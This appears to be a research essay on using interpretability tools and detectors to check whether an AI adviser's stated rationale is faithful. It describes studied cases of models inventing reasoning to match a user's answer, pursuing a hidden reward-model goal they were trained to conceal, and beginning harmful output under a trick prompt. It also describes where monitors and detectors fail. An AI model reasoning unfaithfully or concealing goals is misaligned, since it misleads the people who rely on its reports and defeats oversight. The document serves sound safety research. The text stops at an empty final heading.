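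In the remaining case, the problem was to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to reach 4. In the graph, the 0.8 comes from the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5. Haiku had divided the user's answer by 5 and presented the result as the cosine. The actual cosine is about 0.76 (in radians), so a rough check would not have caught the invented figure.

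The researchers tested this interpretation by suppressing features inside the model. Suppressing the features for "4 divided by 5 is 0.8", or those that promote writing an 8, made an answer beginning with 8 less likely. Suppressing the features for the 4, the 5 or dividing by 5 moved the model's figure away from 0.8.

They also varied the answer that the user suggested. With the cosine, Haiku's chain of thought consistently ended at whatever number the user had named. With the square root, Haiku second-guessed itself a little but always found that the root of 64 is 8 and gave the correct final answer. This is the most convincing evidence because it involves no tampering with the model. It is also specific. Disturbing a model's activations can change its answer for many reasons, but the answer would be unlikely to keep matching the user's number by accident.

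### The minister's note as a suggested answer

The private secretary's note plays the same part as the user's answer of 4. Suppose the briefing file gives the storm's position and speed but no arrival time. The adviser writes that the storm will reach the strait in about 18 hours, which is too soon for the ships to stay. The adviser may have estimated 18 hours from the forecast, as in the square root case. Or the note may have already inclined the adviser towards withdrawal, and the adviser then produced an arrival time to support it, as in the cosine case.

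A certifier could replace the note with one saying that the minister wants the ships to stay, and leave the forecast unchanged. If the estimated arrival time then changes from 18 hours to 40, the estimate depended on the minister's wishes. If it stays at 18, the note did not affect the estimate, though it may have affected something else.

The ship case is harder than the cosine case in one respect. In the cosine case, a suggested answer of 4 requires an intermediate figure of 0.8, which leaves a recognisable trace. An adviser that prefers withdrawal could give any number of arrival times, or give no false figure and simply describe the storm in a more worried tone. But the adviser can read the forecast, whereas Haiku had no honest way to find the cosine. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that models may fall back on unfaithful reasoning when a question is too hard for them. If so, the note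 is most dangerous when the file does not settle the matter, which is also when the minister most needs advice.

### A model trained to hide its goal

An undisclosed factor may also be a lasting tendency that appears nowhere in the file. To study one, Lindsey and colleagues used a model that Marks and colleagues had built with a hidden tendency. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its responses and sometimes scores odd habits too highly. Marks and colleagues trained their model on documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed such habits, then trained it to show some of them and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also showed listed habits that it had not been trained to show, which suggests that it had acquired a general goal of getting high scores from reward models.

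Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder on this model and found a feature that, in ordinary text, is active almost only in passages about the study or the habits in it. They then gave the model 100 short questions and statements formatted as dialogues between a human and an assistant, and the feature was active in all 100. When they gave the model the same sentences without the dialogue format, the feature was active in only one, a request for a poem about rain in Paris, and one of the habits concerns poems.

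That habit is to follow a poem with an extra verse about the poem itself. When the researchers suppressed this feature and several related ones, the probability of the extra verse fell from about 48 to about 12 percent. Another habit is to recommend calling the emergency services whenever the law comes up. At the end of an answer about top law schools, 42 percent of 50 sampled continuations made this recommendation, and 56 percent urged the user to vote, another habit on the list. With the features suppressed, the figures fell to 6 percent and zero.

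Activity in 100 of 100 dialogues shows that the model represents the subject whenever it acts as an assistant. An auditor would want to know that, but it does not show that the goal shaped any particular answer. The drop from 48 to 12 percent does show an effect on the answer.

In the remaining example, the model is asked for the best ingredient for a soup and answers "Chocolate", since adding chocolate to recipes is another habit on the list, and one it had practised. In the graph, the features for the hidden goal contribute only weakly to this answer. Ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs, contribute more strongly, through paths that don't involve the goal. Lindsey and colleagues infer that training had also given the model a direct habit of mentioning chocolate. Yet setting the goal features to negative values was enough to change the answer to "vegetables".

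So a weak path can still change the answer, and a certifier can't dismiss the note just because its edge in the graph is weak. But pushing a feature below zero does more than remove its influence, so we can't infer that a model without the hidden goal would have said "vegetables". For the same reason, a certifier who has suppressed the note's features should also delete the note and ask the model again.

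### Why a single path can refute a rationale

A minister who reads about fuel, a submarine and a storm will assume that nothing else important lay behind the advice. To disprove this, the certifier needs to find only one path from the note to "withdraw" and confirm it in the original model. The rest of the computation can remain unexplained. It may contain further causes, but it can't cancel an effect that the certifier has measured in the model's answer, because that measurement already reflects everything else the model does.

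Whether the path contradicts a certificate depends on what was certified and on the size of the note's effect. Suppose "withdraw" has a probability of 80 percent with the note and 65 percent without it. The rationale then leaves out a real influence, but the adviser would have recommended withdrawal anyway, so the strong certificate ("no undisclosed factor was decisive") is still true. If the probability without the note is instead 30 percent and "keep" becomes the most likely recommendation, the strong certificate is false. Neither case contradicts the weak certificate, which requires only that the three stated reasons had some influence.

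A claim to have followed a procedure is harder to refute. Finding that Haiku adds by estimating the size of the sum and looking up its last digit does not prove that it doesn't also carry the 1 somewhere, because models often do the same job in several ways at once. The evidence against carrying is good, but part of it is that no carrying has been found. The cosine case is clearer because the stated procedure is incompatible with the confirmed path. A genuine calculation of the cosine of 23423 cannot depend on the answer the user got by hand.

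A path counts as confirmed only if suppressing its features has a larger effect than suppressing those of a control of the kind Eftekharizadeh proposes. In the ships example, a suitable control is a note of the same length from the same private secretary about the minister's travel plans. If suppressing that note's features by the same amount lowers "withdraw" just as much, the certifier has shown only that the adviser is easy to disturb.

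Freezing attention can also mislead a certifier. Ameisen and colleagues keep attention fixed during their interventions as well as in the graph, and in at least one case this changed the result. Lindsey and colleagues studied a trick prompt that got Haiku to begin explaining how to make a bomb before it refused. When they switched off the features that mark the start of a new sentence, the model refused directly if attention was frozen but went on complying if attention could respond. A certifier should therefore repeat the experiment with attention free to change, and rely on that version for any claim about what the adviser would have recommended.

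### How far the examples carry over

Lindsey and colleagues call their chain-of-thought examples somewhat artificial, and they are, because nobody plants a suggested answer in a real briefing file as a test. This artificiality limits what we can say about how often the method would catch a bad rationale, as does the researchers' estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But if the certifier finds the path from the note to the recommendation, confirms it, and sees the recommendation change when the note is removed, that refutes the stated rationale even if the method would have failed on the next file.

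The researchers also knew about the suggested answer and the hidden goal before they looked, and they acknowledge that an auditor with no such guess would have a harder task. In the cosine case, changing the suggested answer would have exposed the problem without any graph. In the ship case, the certifier could similarly read the note in the file and know what to look for, but no document would prompt them to look for a habit like the hidden goal.

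However, a graph can contradict what researchers expect, at least for rhyming couplets. When Lindsey and colleagues studied how the model Haiku writes them, they expected it to improvise and find a rhyme at the end of the line. The graph showed candidate rhymes already active before the line began. When they inserted a different planned word in 25 poems, the model ended the line with that word 70 percent of the time.

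The missing explanation of attention matters more. The graph of the cosine shows that the user's 4 fed into the 0.8, but not why the model attended to the 4. This is still enough to refute the model's stated reasoning, but the minister would also want to know the cause. If the adviser defers to ministers in general, it needs retraining or replacing, but if it gave the note too much weight because it was the last page of the file, reordering the pages may be enough.

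*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) makes some progress in explaining why a model attends from one token to another. The amount of attention depends on a score of the form x(q)ᵀ W x(k), where x(q) and x(k) are the lists of numbers at the two tokens and W is a table of weights. Writing each list as a sum of features turns the score into a sum over pairs of features, and the largest terms show which pairs caused the attention. For example, when a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The older graphs showed only that it had attended to the earlier "Sally". The new analysis found that part of the reason was a feature for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed that feature from the attention computation, the model guessed other aunts' names instead.

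Kamath and colleagues describe these as first attempts, and their method doesn't yet automatically identify why the model didn't attend to other tokens. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* still describes the field as lacking tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, now offers graphs that include attention, but it does so for Qwen3-1.7B, which is very small by current standards.

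In the case of the ships, this gap could hide the note's influence altogether. Ameisen and colleagues found a harmless example of the problem when they asked a model to complete an acronym for the "National Digital Analytics Group". The graph shows almost no influence from the word "National", which they suspect worked mainly by directing attention. If the note worked the same way, by steering the adviser's attention to the storm, a graph made with attention frozen would show a strong path from the storm to "withdraw" and little or nothing from the note, just as an honest adviser's graph would.

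## Why a match is harder to establish than a mismatch

If an attribution graph shows a strong path from the storm to "withdraw" and none from the note, the certifier has found no evidence against the adviser's stated reasoning. The note may still have influenced the advice, because the graph leaves out much of what the model does.

### Two pieces of medical advice

The closest published example of a confirmed recommendation is medical. Lindsey and colleagues told Haiku about a 32-year-old woman who was thirty weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. They asked what one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Haiku answered "visual disturbances", explaining that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and that disturbed vision can be a sign of the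 severe form.

The graph supports this explanation. Features for pregnancy and, less strongly, for blood pressure activate features for preeclampsia, a word that is not in the prompt. These activate features for other symptoms of the condition, including disturbed vision. Other active features represent disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Haiku's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder inflammation. This is good evidence because random damage to the model would be unlikely to produce a symptom of the other illness in the graph.

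So preeclampsia, the stated reason, did influence the advice. It is less clear whether anything else did. Lindsey and colleagues call their diagram a partial account and mention many other active medical features, some with no obvious bearing on the diagnosis. They also warn that the case doesn't show interpretability tools are good enough to justify trusting a model's medical answers without a human expert.

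In another case, a man of 45 has been tired and breathless for a month, and his ankles swell by evening. Haiku's proposed question was about chest pain, and its rationale was that chest pain would point to a more acute, possibly life-threatening heart condition and make the case more urgent. A doctor might well agree, since chest pain helps distinguish acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart) from heart failure.

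In the graph, the swollen ankles and the breathlessness activate features for heart failure, as expected. But features for acute coronary syndrome also make Haiku more likely to say "chest", and they receive only weak input from any of the man's symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether Haiku had weighed how likely chest pain is under each diagnosis, or whether the danger of acute coronary syndrome, which Haiku's rationale relied on, had played any part. Haiku may have reasoned like a doctor, or it may simply associate heart patients with chest pain, so a certifier could neither confirm nor refute its rationale.

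### What a clean inspection is worth

One confirmed path from the note to "withdraw" is enough to refute the ship adviser's rationale. The strong certificate requires much more, because the certifier must show that no undisclosed factor was decisive. Any part of the computation that the certifier can't see might contain such a factor, so every blind spot weakens a confirmation without weakening a refutation.

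Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose that one in five recommendations like this has a decisive undisclosed factor. An inspection detects such a factor with probability d and never raises a false alarm. After an inspection that finds nothing, the probability that there is a decisive undisclosed factor anyway is

0.2(1 − d) / (0.2(1 − d) + 0.8).

If d is 0.9, the probability falls from 20 percent to about 2 percent. If d is 0.25, it falls only to about 16 percent, so the minister has learned little. A positive finding would establish a mismatch in either case, because we assumed no false alarms.

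Lindsey and colleagues don't estimate d. They succeeded on about a quarter of prompts, but that figure isn't a detection rate, because it covers all kinds of behaviour and depends on what they found satisfying. Still, it gives a certifier little reason to assume d is close to 0.9, especially as they say even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### How much the graphs leave out

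Ameisen and colleagues measured how closely their readable copy matched the original, mostly on their 18-layer research model. The best copy of that model predicted the same next token as the original only half the time. The average error in reproducing the MLPs' outputs, relative to the size of those outputs, was about 11.5 percent for the research model and 21.7 percent for Haiku, the model that people actually used.

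In an attribution graph, these errors appear as corrections that make the copy match the original, which Ameisen and colleagues call error nodes. An error node influences other nodes, but nothing in the graph leads into it and nobody can interpret it. Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Completeness is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes, with more weight on the influential nodes. Replacement is stricter because it counts only influence that a reader can trace from the output all the way back to the words of the prompt.

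A representative graph from the research model, which appears to explain why the model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Replacement is lower because gaps accumulate along a path. If a fifth of the input is unexplained at each of two steps, only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of it can be traced through both. If a graph in the ship case scored similarly, nearly two fifths of the influence on "withdraw" would start at nodes whose causes the certifier can't see, and the note could be one of those causes.

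Making a graph readable reduces its coverage further. For an acronym prompt in the same evaluations, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 for completeness. The default pruning reduced it to 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and a version with 27 nodes scored 0.58.

Unusual text can make the method fail entirely. When someone asked Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, it refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. A naval file full of code names and abbreviations might cause a similar problem.

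Ameisen and colleagues also disturbed the research model and its corrected copy in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes still pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The discrepancies then grew considerably from layer to layer, and the size of the changes became less reliable than their direction. The results were better in another test on 20 prompts, where the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The graphs are therefore a fairly good guide to which features are worth testing, but for the strong certificate they would also have to show reliably which features the certifier may ignore.

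### Silent features and parallel paths

Attribution graphs normally show only active features, but a model's answer can also depend on a feature that something else has switched off. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default in conversations, and recognising a name suppresses them. When Lindsey and colleagues asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku didn't recognise the name and said it could not find a record of him. When they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he didn't write. Features that signal a familiar name had partly suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the familiar-name features, Haiku eventually declined to answer.

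The false answer thus depended on features that had become inactive, which an ordinary graph would not include. Nearly all of the transcoder's 30 million features are inactive on any one prompt, so a certifier can't check them one at a time. Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant ones by comparing prompts with a familiar and an unfamiliar name. A certifier could similarly compare the minister's file with a copy that lacks the note, and might find that the note had switched off a feature for "reasons to stay". But the certifier can make that comparison only because they already suspect the note.

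Models also tend to reach an answer by several paths at once. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. One path goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento", so the step through Texas does affect the answer. But the graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin. The researchers found several paths in almost every prompt they studied, and in the soup example a weak path could still change the answer.

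A certifier who confirms a path from fuel to "withdraw" has therefore not ruled out another path from the note. Finding the first path may even lead the certifier to miss the second, because a path that matches the stated reasons looks like a good place to stop searching.

### How far the later work repairs the graphs

Attention was the largest known gap in the original method, and Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where this gap made their graphs "essentially useless". For example, they asked Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Haiku chose B. The graph attributed this answer to the letter B appearing beside the second option, but did not show why Haiku preferred that option.

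Kamath and colleagues' later method gives a better answer. A model's attention layers consist of many heads, each of which separately computes how much to draw on each earlier token. A fairly small group of heads carried the B to Haiku's answer, and they attended to option B because of a "correct answer" feature on its text. Suppressing this feature on option B and adding it to another option changed Haiku's choice.

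The method has also produced results that the researchers did not expect. Kamath and colleagues found that when Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads respond when a colour and an object fit together, and others respond when they clash. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads was enough to change Haiku's answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers found no clear evidence that Haiku recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the one in the question, as they had expected.

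The fix is incomplete even in these examples. Kamath and colleagues wanted to know how Haiku had recognised 1945 as the correct answer, but error nodes hid the inputs that came from other parts of the question. They still have to search by hand for features that steer attention away from a token. The note could work this way, by turning the adviser's attention away from the reasons to stay.

The new method also has a drawback. To keep track of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues use a different set of features at each layer, and contributions through the MLPs are no longer the simple products they were in the original graphs. They warn that these contributions may be hard to interpret or may hold only for the exact prompt. A certifier using this method would have a much better chance of discovering that the note had directed attention to the storm, but still could not rule it out because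 the graph showed no sign of it.

### When a test changes the computation

Interventions measure effects in the original model, so they are supposed to compensate for the weaknesses of the graphs. But a model can react to the intervention itself. Kamath and colleagues had to alter many attention heads, roughly 3 to 10 percent of them, to stop Haiku from repeating the name "Sally". They suspect that when one head stops attending to the name, a later head takes over. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many.

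A study from Brown University found a similar problem with written reasoning. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, 256 additions of three-digit numbers with the working written out. They changed a digit in one step and checked whether the model's next number changed to match. For example, if they changed 511 to 611 in "511 + 30 = 541", a model that relies on its working should write 641. Averaged over five kinds of step, the model followed the change only 39.3 percent of the time.

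Kang and colleagues suspected that the model had detected the mistake and stopped relying on the altered number, rather than mostly ignoring its working all along. They tested this on the second addition in the working, where the model followed the change 21.1 percent of the time. They recorded how the model distributes its attention on 20 other, unaltered problems, then forced it to use those attention patterns on the altered ones. The model then followed the change 73.3 percent of the time. With attention patterns from altered problems, the figure was 14.7 percent, so fixing the attention patterns did not by itself cause the increase. The model apparently uses this step in ordinary working but stops relying on it when someone alters it.

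For the ship case, letting attention respond is still the right way to find out what the adviser would have recommended on a different file. But the same test can mislead a certifier about how the adviser reached its recommendation on the original file, because the adviser may use a different process when the file changes. Freezing attention can reveal the original process, but it forces the model into a state it might never reach by itself.

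A certifier would try to separate the effect of the tonnage figures from that of the officer's remark that the tanks are "worryingly low" by changing the figures to show full tanks and leaving the remark alone. The adviser might detect the contradiction and disregard figures it would normally use, so the certifier should also test a file in which both the figures and the remark indicate full tanks.

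The Brown study covers one simple task with a known right answer, which the model can return to when its working goes wrong. A decision about ships has no such answer, so the effect may be weaker there. Kang and colleagues also cite Makelov and colleagues, who found the opposite error, in which an intervention activates a dormant path and makes an unimportant part of the model appear to matter. A certifier could therefore wrongly confirm a stated reason as well as wrongly dismiss one.

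### Several explanations of one network

Someone who could see the adviser's whole computation might still not know how it reached its recommendation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests in interpretability single out one explanation of a network's behaviour. Borrowing a term from statistics, they call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes.

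A staircase light with a switch at each end shows the difficulty. The light is on when exactly one switch is up. Let A and B be 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down. A small network can control the light with two internal numbers, h₁ and h₂:

h₁ = A + B

h₂ = 1 if both switches are up, otherwise 0

output = h₁ − 2h₂, where 0 means off and anything above 0 means on.

| A | B | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
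|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Someone could interpret h₁ as "at least one switch is up", counting 1 and 2 as yes. The network would then compute whether any switch is up and make an exception when both are. Someone else could interpret h₁ as "exactly one switch is up", counting 1 as yes and 0 and 2 as no. In that case, h₁ already contains the answer and the output only copies it. Both interpretations fit every row of the table.

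An intervention can decide between them. If we set h₁ to 2 and leave h₂ at 0, the output is 2 and the light is on. This fits "at least one" but contradicts "exactly one", which predicts that the light stays off.

Interventions don't always leave a single explanation, however. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on the same function, XOR. The network was small enough for them to check every candidate part of it. They found many smaller circuits inside it that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of each circuit. They also used interventions to test whether the network carried out two different procedures for computing XOR. Both procedures got perfect scores, each at several places in the network.

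Méloux and colleagues discuss three replies. The first is pragmatic and is to require only that an explanation help people predict or control the network. The second is to adopt stricter tests if a unique explanation matters, for instance because people want to feel that they understand the network. The third is to require several complementary kinds of evidence for any explanation.

The pragmatic reply works fairly well for the ships, because both switches matter on every competing account of the light, and the minister mainly needs to know whether the note mattered. It works less well for advice on new situations. Anyone can check all four of the light's possible inputs, but two accounts of the adviser could match on every file the certifier tries and differ on the next one. The existence of competing accounts mainly undermines claims about the adviser's procedure, and neither the weak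 nor the strong certificate makes such a claim.

Nobody can enumerate every explanation of a language model, and careful researchers have had to revise their explanations even of tiny networks that they studied in depth. In their survey of the field, Barez and colleagues describe this happening with networks trained on group operations, such as combining rotations. Chughtai and colleagues explained in 2023 how these networks work. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete. A certifier who had approved the 2023 explanation would have had to correct the certificate twice.

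### What a certifier could still sign

Barez and colleagues consider false confidence perhaps the most insidious risk of this kind of research. They imagine a team that reports "we found no deception circuit" after examining 30 percent of a model's computations, when the circuit is in the other 70 percent. A circuit that is sufficient to produce a behaviour in tests may not be complete, since other paths may produce it too. A feature missing from the replacement model may still be present in the original. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state how much of the model they examined and limit their claims to that part, for example by reporting that they found no deception circuit among the nodes and edges with the top 10 percent of attribution scores.

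Current tools can't support the strong certificate by this standard, because the claim "no undisclosed factor was decisive" covers the whole computation, including the error nodes, the silent features and anything the certifier didn't think to test.

The certifier can still issue the weak certificate, which states only that each of the three stated reasons had some influence. The certifier can confirm this by measuring an effect, as Lindsey and colleagues did with preeclampsia. Some true claims will fail the test because the adviser compensates for the change, so the certifier will sometimes have to withhold a deserved certificate. The weak certificate also does not protect the minister against the note.

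A bounded certificate would offer more. It would state that no factor on a named list was decisive and make no claim about other factors. In the case of the ships, it might read: "We tested the private secretary's note, the order of the pages and the officer's remark about the tanks. None of them, alone or in combination, was decisive for the recommendation to withdraw. We did not test for other undisclosed factors."

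The certifier can do this for a short file and a simple choice. The certifier removes the note, lets the adviser's attention patterns change in response, and runs the adviser several more times. If "keep" were at least as likely as "withdraw" without the note, the chance of five independent runs all recommending withdrawal would be at most 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. Five such runs would be fairly strong evidence that the note was not decisive. As with the stated reasons, the certifier must also test the factors in every combination. Ten factors have 1,023 combinations, so the list has to be short or the certifier has to group the factors.

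These tests change the file and don't require looking inside the model. Interpretability tools are useful for factors that no one can delete from a file, such as the hidden goal in the model that Lindsey and colleagues studied. However, suppressing features gives weaker evidence than deleting a page. The tools can also help the certifier write the list. If the adviser's graph contains an unexpected feature for, say, the minister's re-election, the certifier can add that factor and test it, even if the graph explains only part of the recommendation.

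The value of a bounded certificate depends heavily on who writes the list. A developer that wants a clean result could fill it with harmless items, so the ministry or an independent certifier should write it. They should do so before seeing any results, and may add items afterwards, but should never remove one because it failed. Any sensible list for the ships would include the private secretary's note. Whoever writes the list would find it much harder to anticipate a habit like the one that led a model to end an answer about law schools with advice to call the emergency services.

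## Checking long advice: automated methods and their error rates

A certifier can test a short list of factors by editing the briefing file. To find influences that aren't on the list, the certifier has to look inside the model, which is harder when the advice is long. An attribution graph explains the choice of a single token, but the recommendation might fill two pages, and the chain of thought before it may be even longer.

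For a rough estimate, suppose the two pages contain 50 sentences and 1,000 words, or about 1,300 tokens, and the chain of thought adds another 5,000 tokens. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* reports that fully annotating one graph by hand can take one to two researcher-hours. Its automatic labelling costs about $0.05 for a heavily pruned graph and $0.60 for a denser one.

| What the certifier traces | Graphs | Expert hours by hand | Cost of automatic labels |
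|---|---|---|---|
| One token per sentence of the recommendation | 50 | 50–100 | $3–30 |
| Every token of the recommendation | 1,300 | 1,300–2,600 | $65–780 |
| The chain of thought as well | 6,300 | 6,300–12,600 | $315–3,780 |

At 2,000 working hours a year, the last row would take one expert three to six years, so the check would finish after the storm had passed. Tracing one token per sentence takes one to three weeks, but the certifier must pick the tokens that matter. If Lindsey and colleagues' success rate of about a quarter held, only 12 or 13 of the 50 graphs would give satisfying insight. The automatic labels are cheap, but these prices are for a model with 2 billion parameters and prompts of a sentence or two, and they exclude the interventions needed to confirm each path.

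Even with a complete set of graphs, the certifier would have to trace influence back from graph to graph to explain the recommendation, because each graph takes the preceding text as given. If the private secretary's note influenced the recommendation by prompting a paragraph of worry about the storm, the influence in the graph for "withdraw" appears to start at that paragraph. The note's influence appears only in the graphs for the paragraph itself, perhaps hundreds of tokens earlier.

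The note's influence is harder to find when the adviser uses tools. Because of the note, the adviser might ask a weather service for the storm's earliest possible arrival instead of its expected arrival. The service's reply then appears in the text as a plain fact, and the recommendation may follow logically from it. To find the influence, the certifier would have to trace the wording of the query back to the note.

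### Detecting wrong steps

Since nobody can read thousands of graphs, researchers have trained software to classify them. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, built a detector called CRV for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model with public weights. They replace the model's MLPs with transcoders and compute an attribution graph for each step of a chain of thought. They then reduce each graph to statistics, such as how many features are active, how much influence they have and how densely they connect. A classifier learns from labelled examples which statistics go with wrong steps, without using the meaning of the features.

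The researchers tested CRV on logical expressions, arithmetic and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 50 percent. CRV reached 92 percent on arithmetic, 76 percent on logic and 70 percent on the word problems, and beat every method they compared it with.

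CRV also raises many false alarms. When Zhao and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95 percent of wrong steps, it flagged 37 percent of correct steps in arithmetic, 79 percent in logic and 80 percent in the word problems. Only 0.2 percent of the logic steps were wrong, so in 10,000 of them CRV would catch 19 of the 20 wrong steps and flag about 7,900 correct ones.

The longer a text is, the more likely a detector is to raise a false alarm somewhere in it. Suppose a detector checks 50 sound sentences, its false-alarm rate is the 37 percent from arithmetic, and its errors are independent. The chance that it flags none of them is 0.63⁵⁰, or less than one in a billion. To clear nine out of ten sound texts of that length, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.2 percent per sentence. A certifier could raise the threshold for flagging a sentence, but the detector would then miss more wrong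 steps.

CRV also transfers poorly between kinds of task. After training on arithmetic, it scored 57 percent on the word problems, and after training on the word problems, it scored 46 percent on logic, slightly worse than guessing. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks leave different patterns in the graph. Training on all three together restored most of the performance, so the approach may work wherever there are enough labelled examples, but somebody would first have to produce them for naval advice.

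The graphs can still help find the cause of an error. Llama had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7. CRV flagged that step, and the researchers traced the signal to a feature for multiplication in the last layer. When they set this feature to zero, the model did the addition first and reached the correct answer, 147. But they consider CRV too computationally intensive for practical use as a verifier.

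A more basic reason for a certifier not to rely on CRV is that it detects incorrect reasoning, while the certificate is about whether the reasoning is faithful. If a rationale conceals the note by citing accurate facts about fuel and weather, there is no error for CRV to detect.

### Detecting unfaithful reasoning

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, make the same distinction and target faithfulness directly. Their detector, CIE-Scorer, also works on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. To save effort, it traces only a few tokens per sentence, giving priority to those where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed the rest of the sentence and the text after it.

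The detector then builds two diagrams of the whole chain of thought, with one point for each sentence. Each point in the internal diagram summarises the sentence's attribution graph, and each point in the external diagram summarises the model's activations on the sentence as written. CIE-Scorer matches the two diagrams and adds up the differences in what their points contain and how the points are linked. If the total exceeds a threshold, it classifies the chain of thought as unfaithful.

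Shen and colleagues trained the detector to give small totals to examples labelled faithful and large totals to examples labelled unfaithful, so the total is not a neutral measure of mismatch. They compared the detector's accuracy with that of CRV, retrained for this purpose, and that of a language model that judges the text alone.

| Questions | CIE-Scorer | Judge reading the text | CRV |
|---|---|---|---|
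| Logic | 69.0% | 52.9% | ran out of memory |
| Facts | 78.0% | 61.1% | 68.0% |
| Mathematics | 77.0% | 73.7% | 63.0% |
| Biology | 78.0% | 70.2% | ran out of memory |

Looking inside the model seems to help, though by only three points in mathematics. The paper gives no separate rate of false alarms, but its figures set some limits. It reports F1 scores, where

F1 = 2c / (2c + e),

c is the number of unfaithful examples caught and e is the number of errors of either kind. On the factual questions F1 was 71.5 percent. With 100 examples and 22 errors, this makes c about 28. If all 22 errors were misses, the detector caught only 56 percent of the unfaithful examples. If all were false alarms, it caught every one but flagged 30 percent of the faithful ones. (This assumes that F1 refers to the unfaithful class.) A certifier would want to know which of these is closer to the truth.

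A detector trained on biology did about as well on logic as one trained on logic, but F1 fell to less than half in most transfers to or from mathematics.

The labels are the main weakness, because they can only reflect what shows in the text. People assigned them using set criteria, chiefly whether the chain of thought justifies an answer already chosen and whether its steps fail to connect with the question or the answer. A reader of the adviser's chain of thought about fuel, a submarine and a storm would probably call it faithful, since all three support withdrawal. A detector trained on such labels could learn to pass the rationale that the minister most needs it to catch.

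Hint experiments avoid this problem because the researchers know that the hint changed the answer, but the results so far are weak. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports the AUROC of probes on three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and four kinds of hint. It ranged from 61 to 70 percent when each probe covered one kind of hint, and from 57 to 59 percent when a single probe covered all four.

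### Answers that come before the reasons

If a model has already settled on an answer, the chain of thought that follows can't have produced it. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* summarises work on performative reasoning by Boppana and colleagues, who used probes to look for such cases. They mainly studied DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained the probes to predict a model's final multiple-choice answer from its activations at any point in the chain of thought. They also gave another language model the text up to that point and asked it to infer the first model's final answer.

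On MMLU, a set of general knowledge questions, the best probes averaged 88 percent accuracy across the chain of thought. They could often read the answer from the start, well before a model reading the text could infer it. On GPQA, which has harder questions, the accuracy of both the probes and the text-reading model started low and rose together, which suggests that the models being probed were still working out their answers. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95 percent confident cut its token use on MMLU by 68 percent and kept nearly 97 percent of its original accuracy.

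The probe's design mattered a great deal. These probes combine activations from the whole text so far. Simpler probes that read one token at a time reached at most 32 percent accuracy, when guessing would give 25 percent. A certifier who had tried only the simpler probes might have concluded that the activations did not yet contain the answer.

If a probe shows that the adviser had settled on "withdraw" before writing about fuel, the passage about fuel probably contributed little to the decision. But the adviser could have used the fuel figures while reading the file, so "because fuel is low" might still be true. The probe also would not show whether the note caused the decision. Goodfire measures the gap between what a model's activations reveal and what its text reveals, so its figures are not detection rates for undisclosed factors.

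A related measure is how far a model's confidence in its answer falls when a single step of its chain of thought is corrupted. In three families of models, on syntactic, logical and arithmetic tasks, steps after about the first 70 to 85 percent of the chain had little or even a negative effect on the answer. The measure indicates which sentences mattered but has no error rate for detecting unfaithfulness. It could also underrate a sentence's importance, since Kang and colleagues found that a model can stop relying on a step once it has been altered.

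### A model trained to use hints silently

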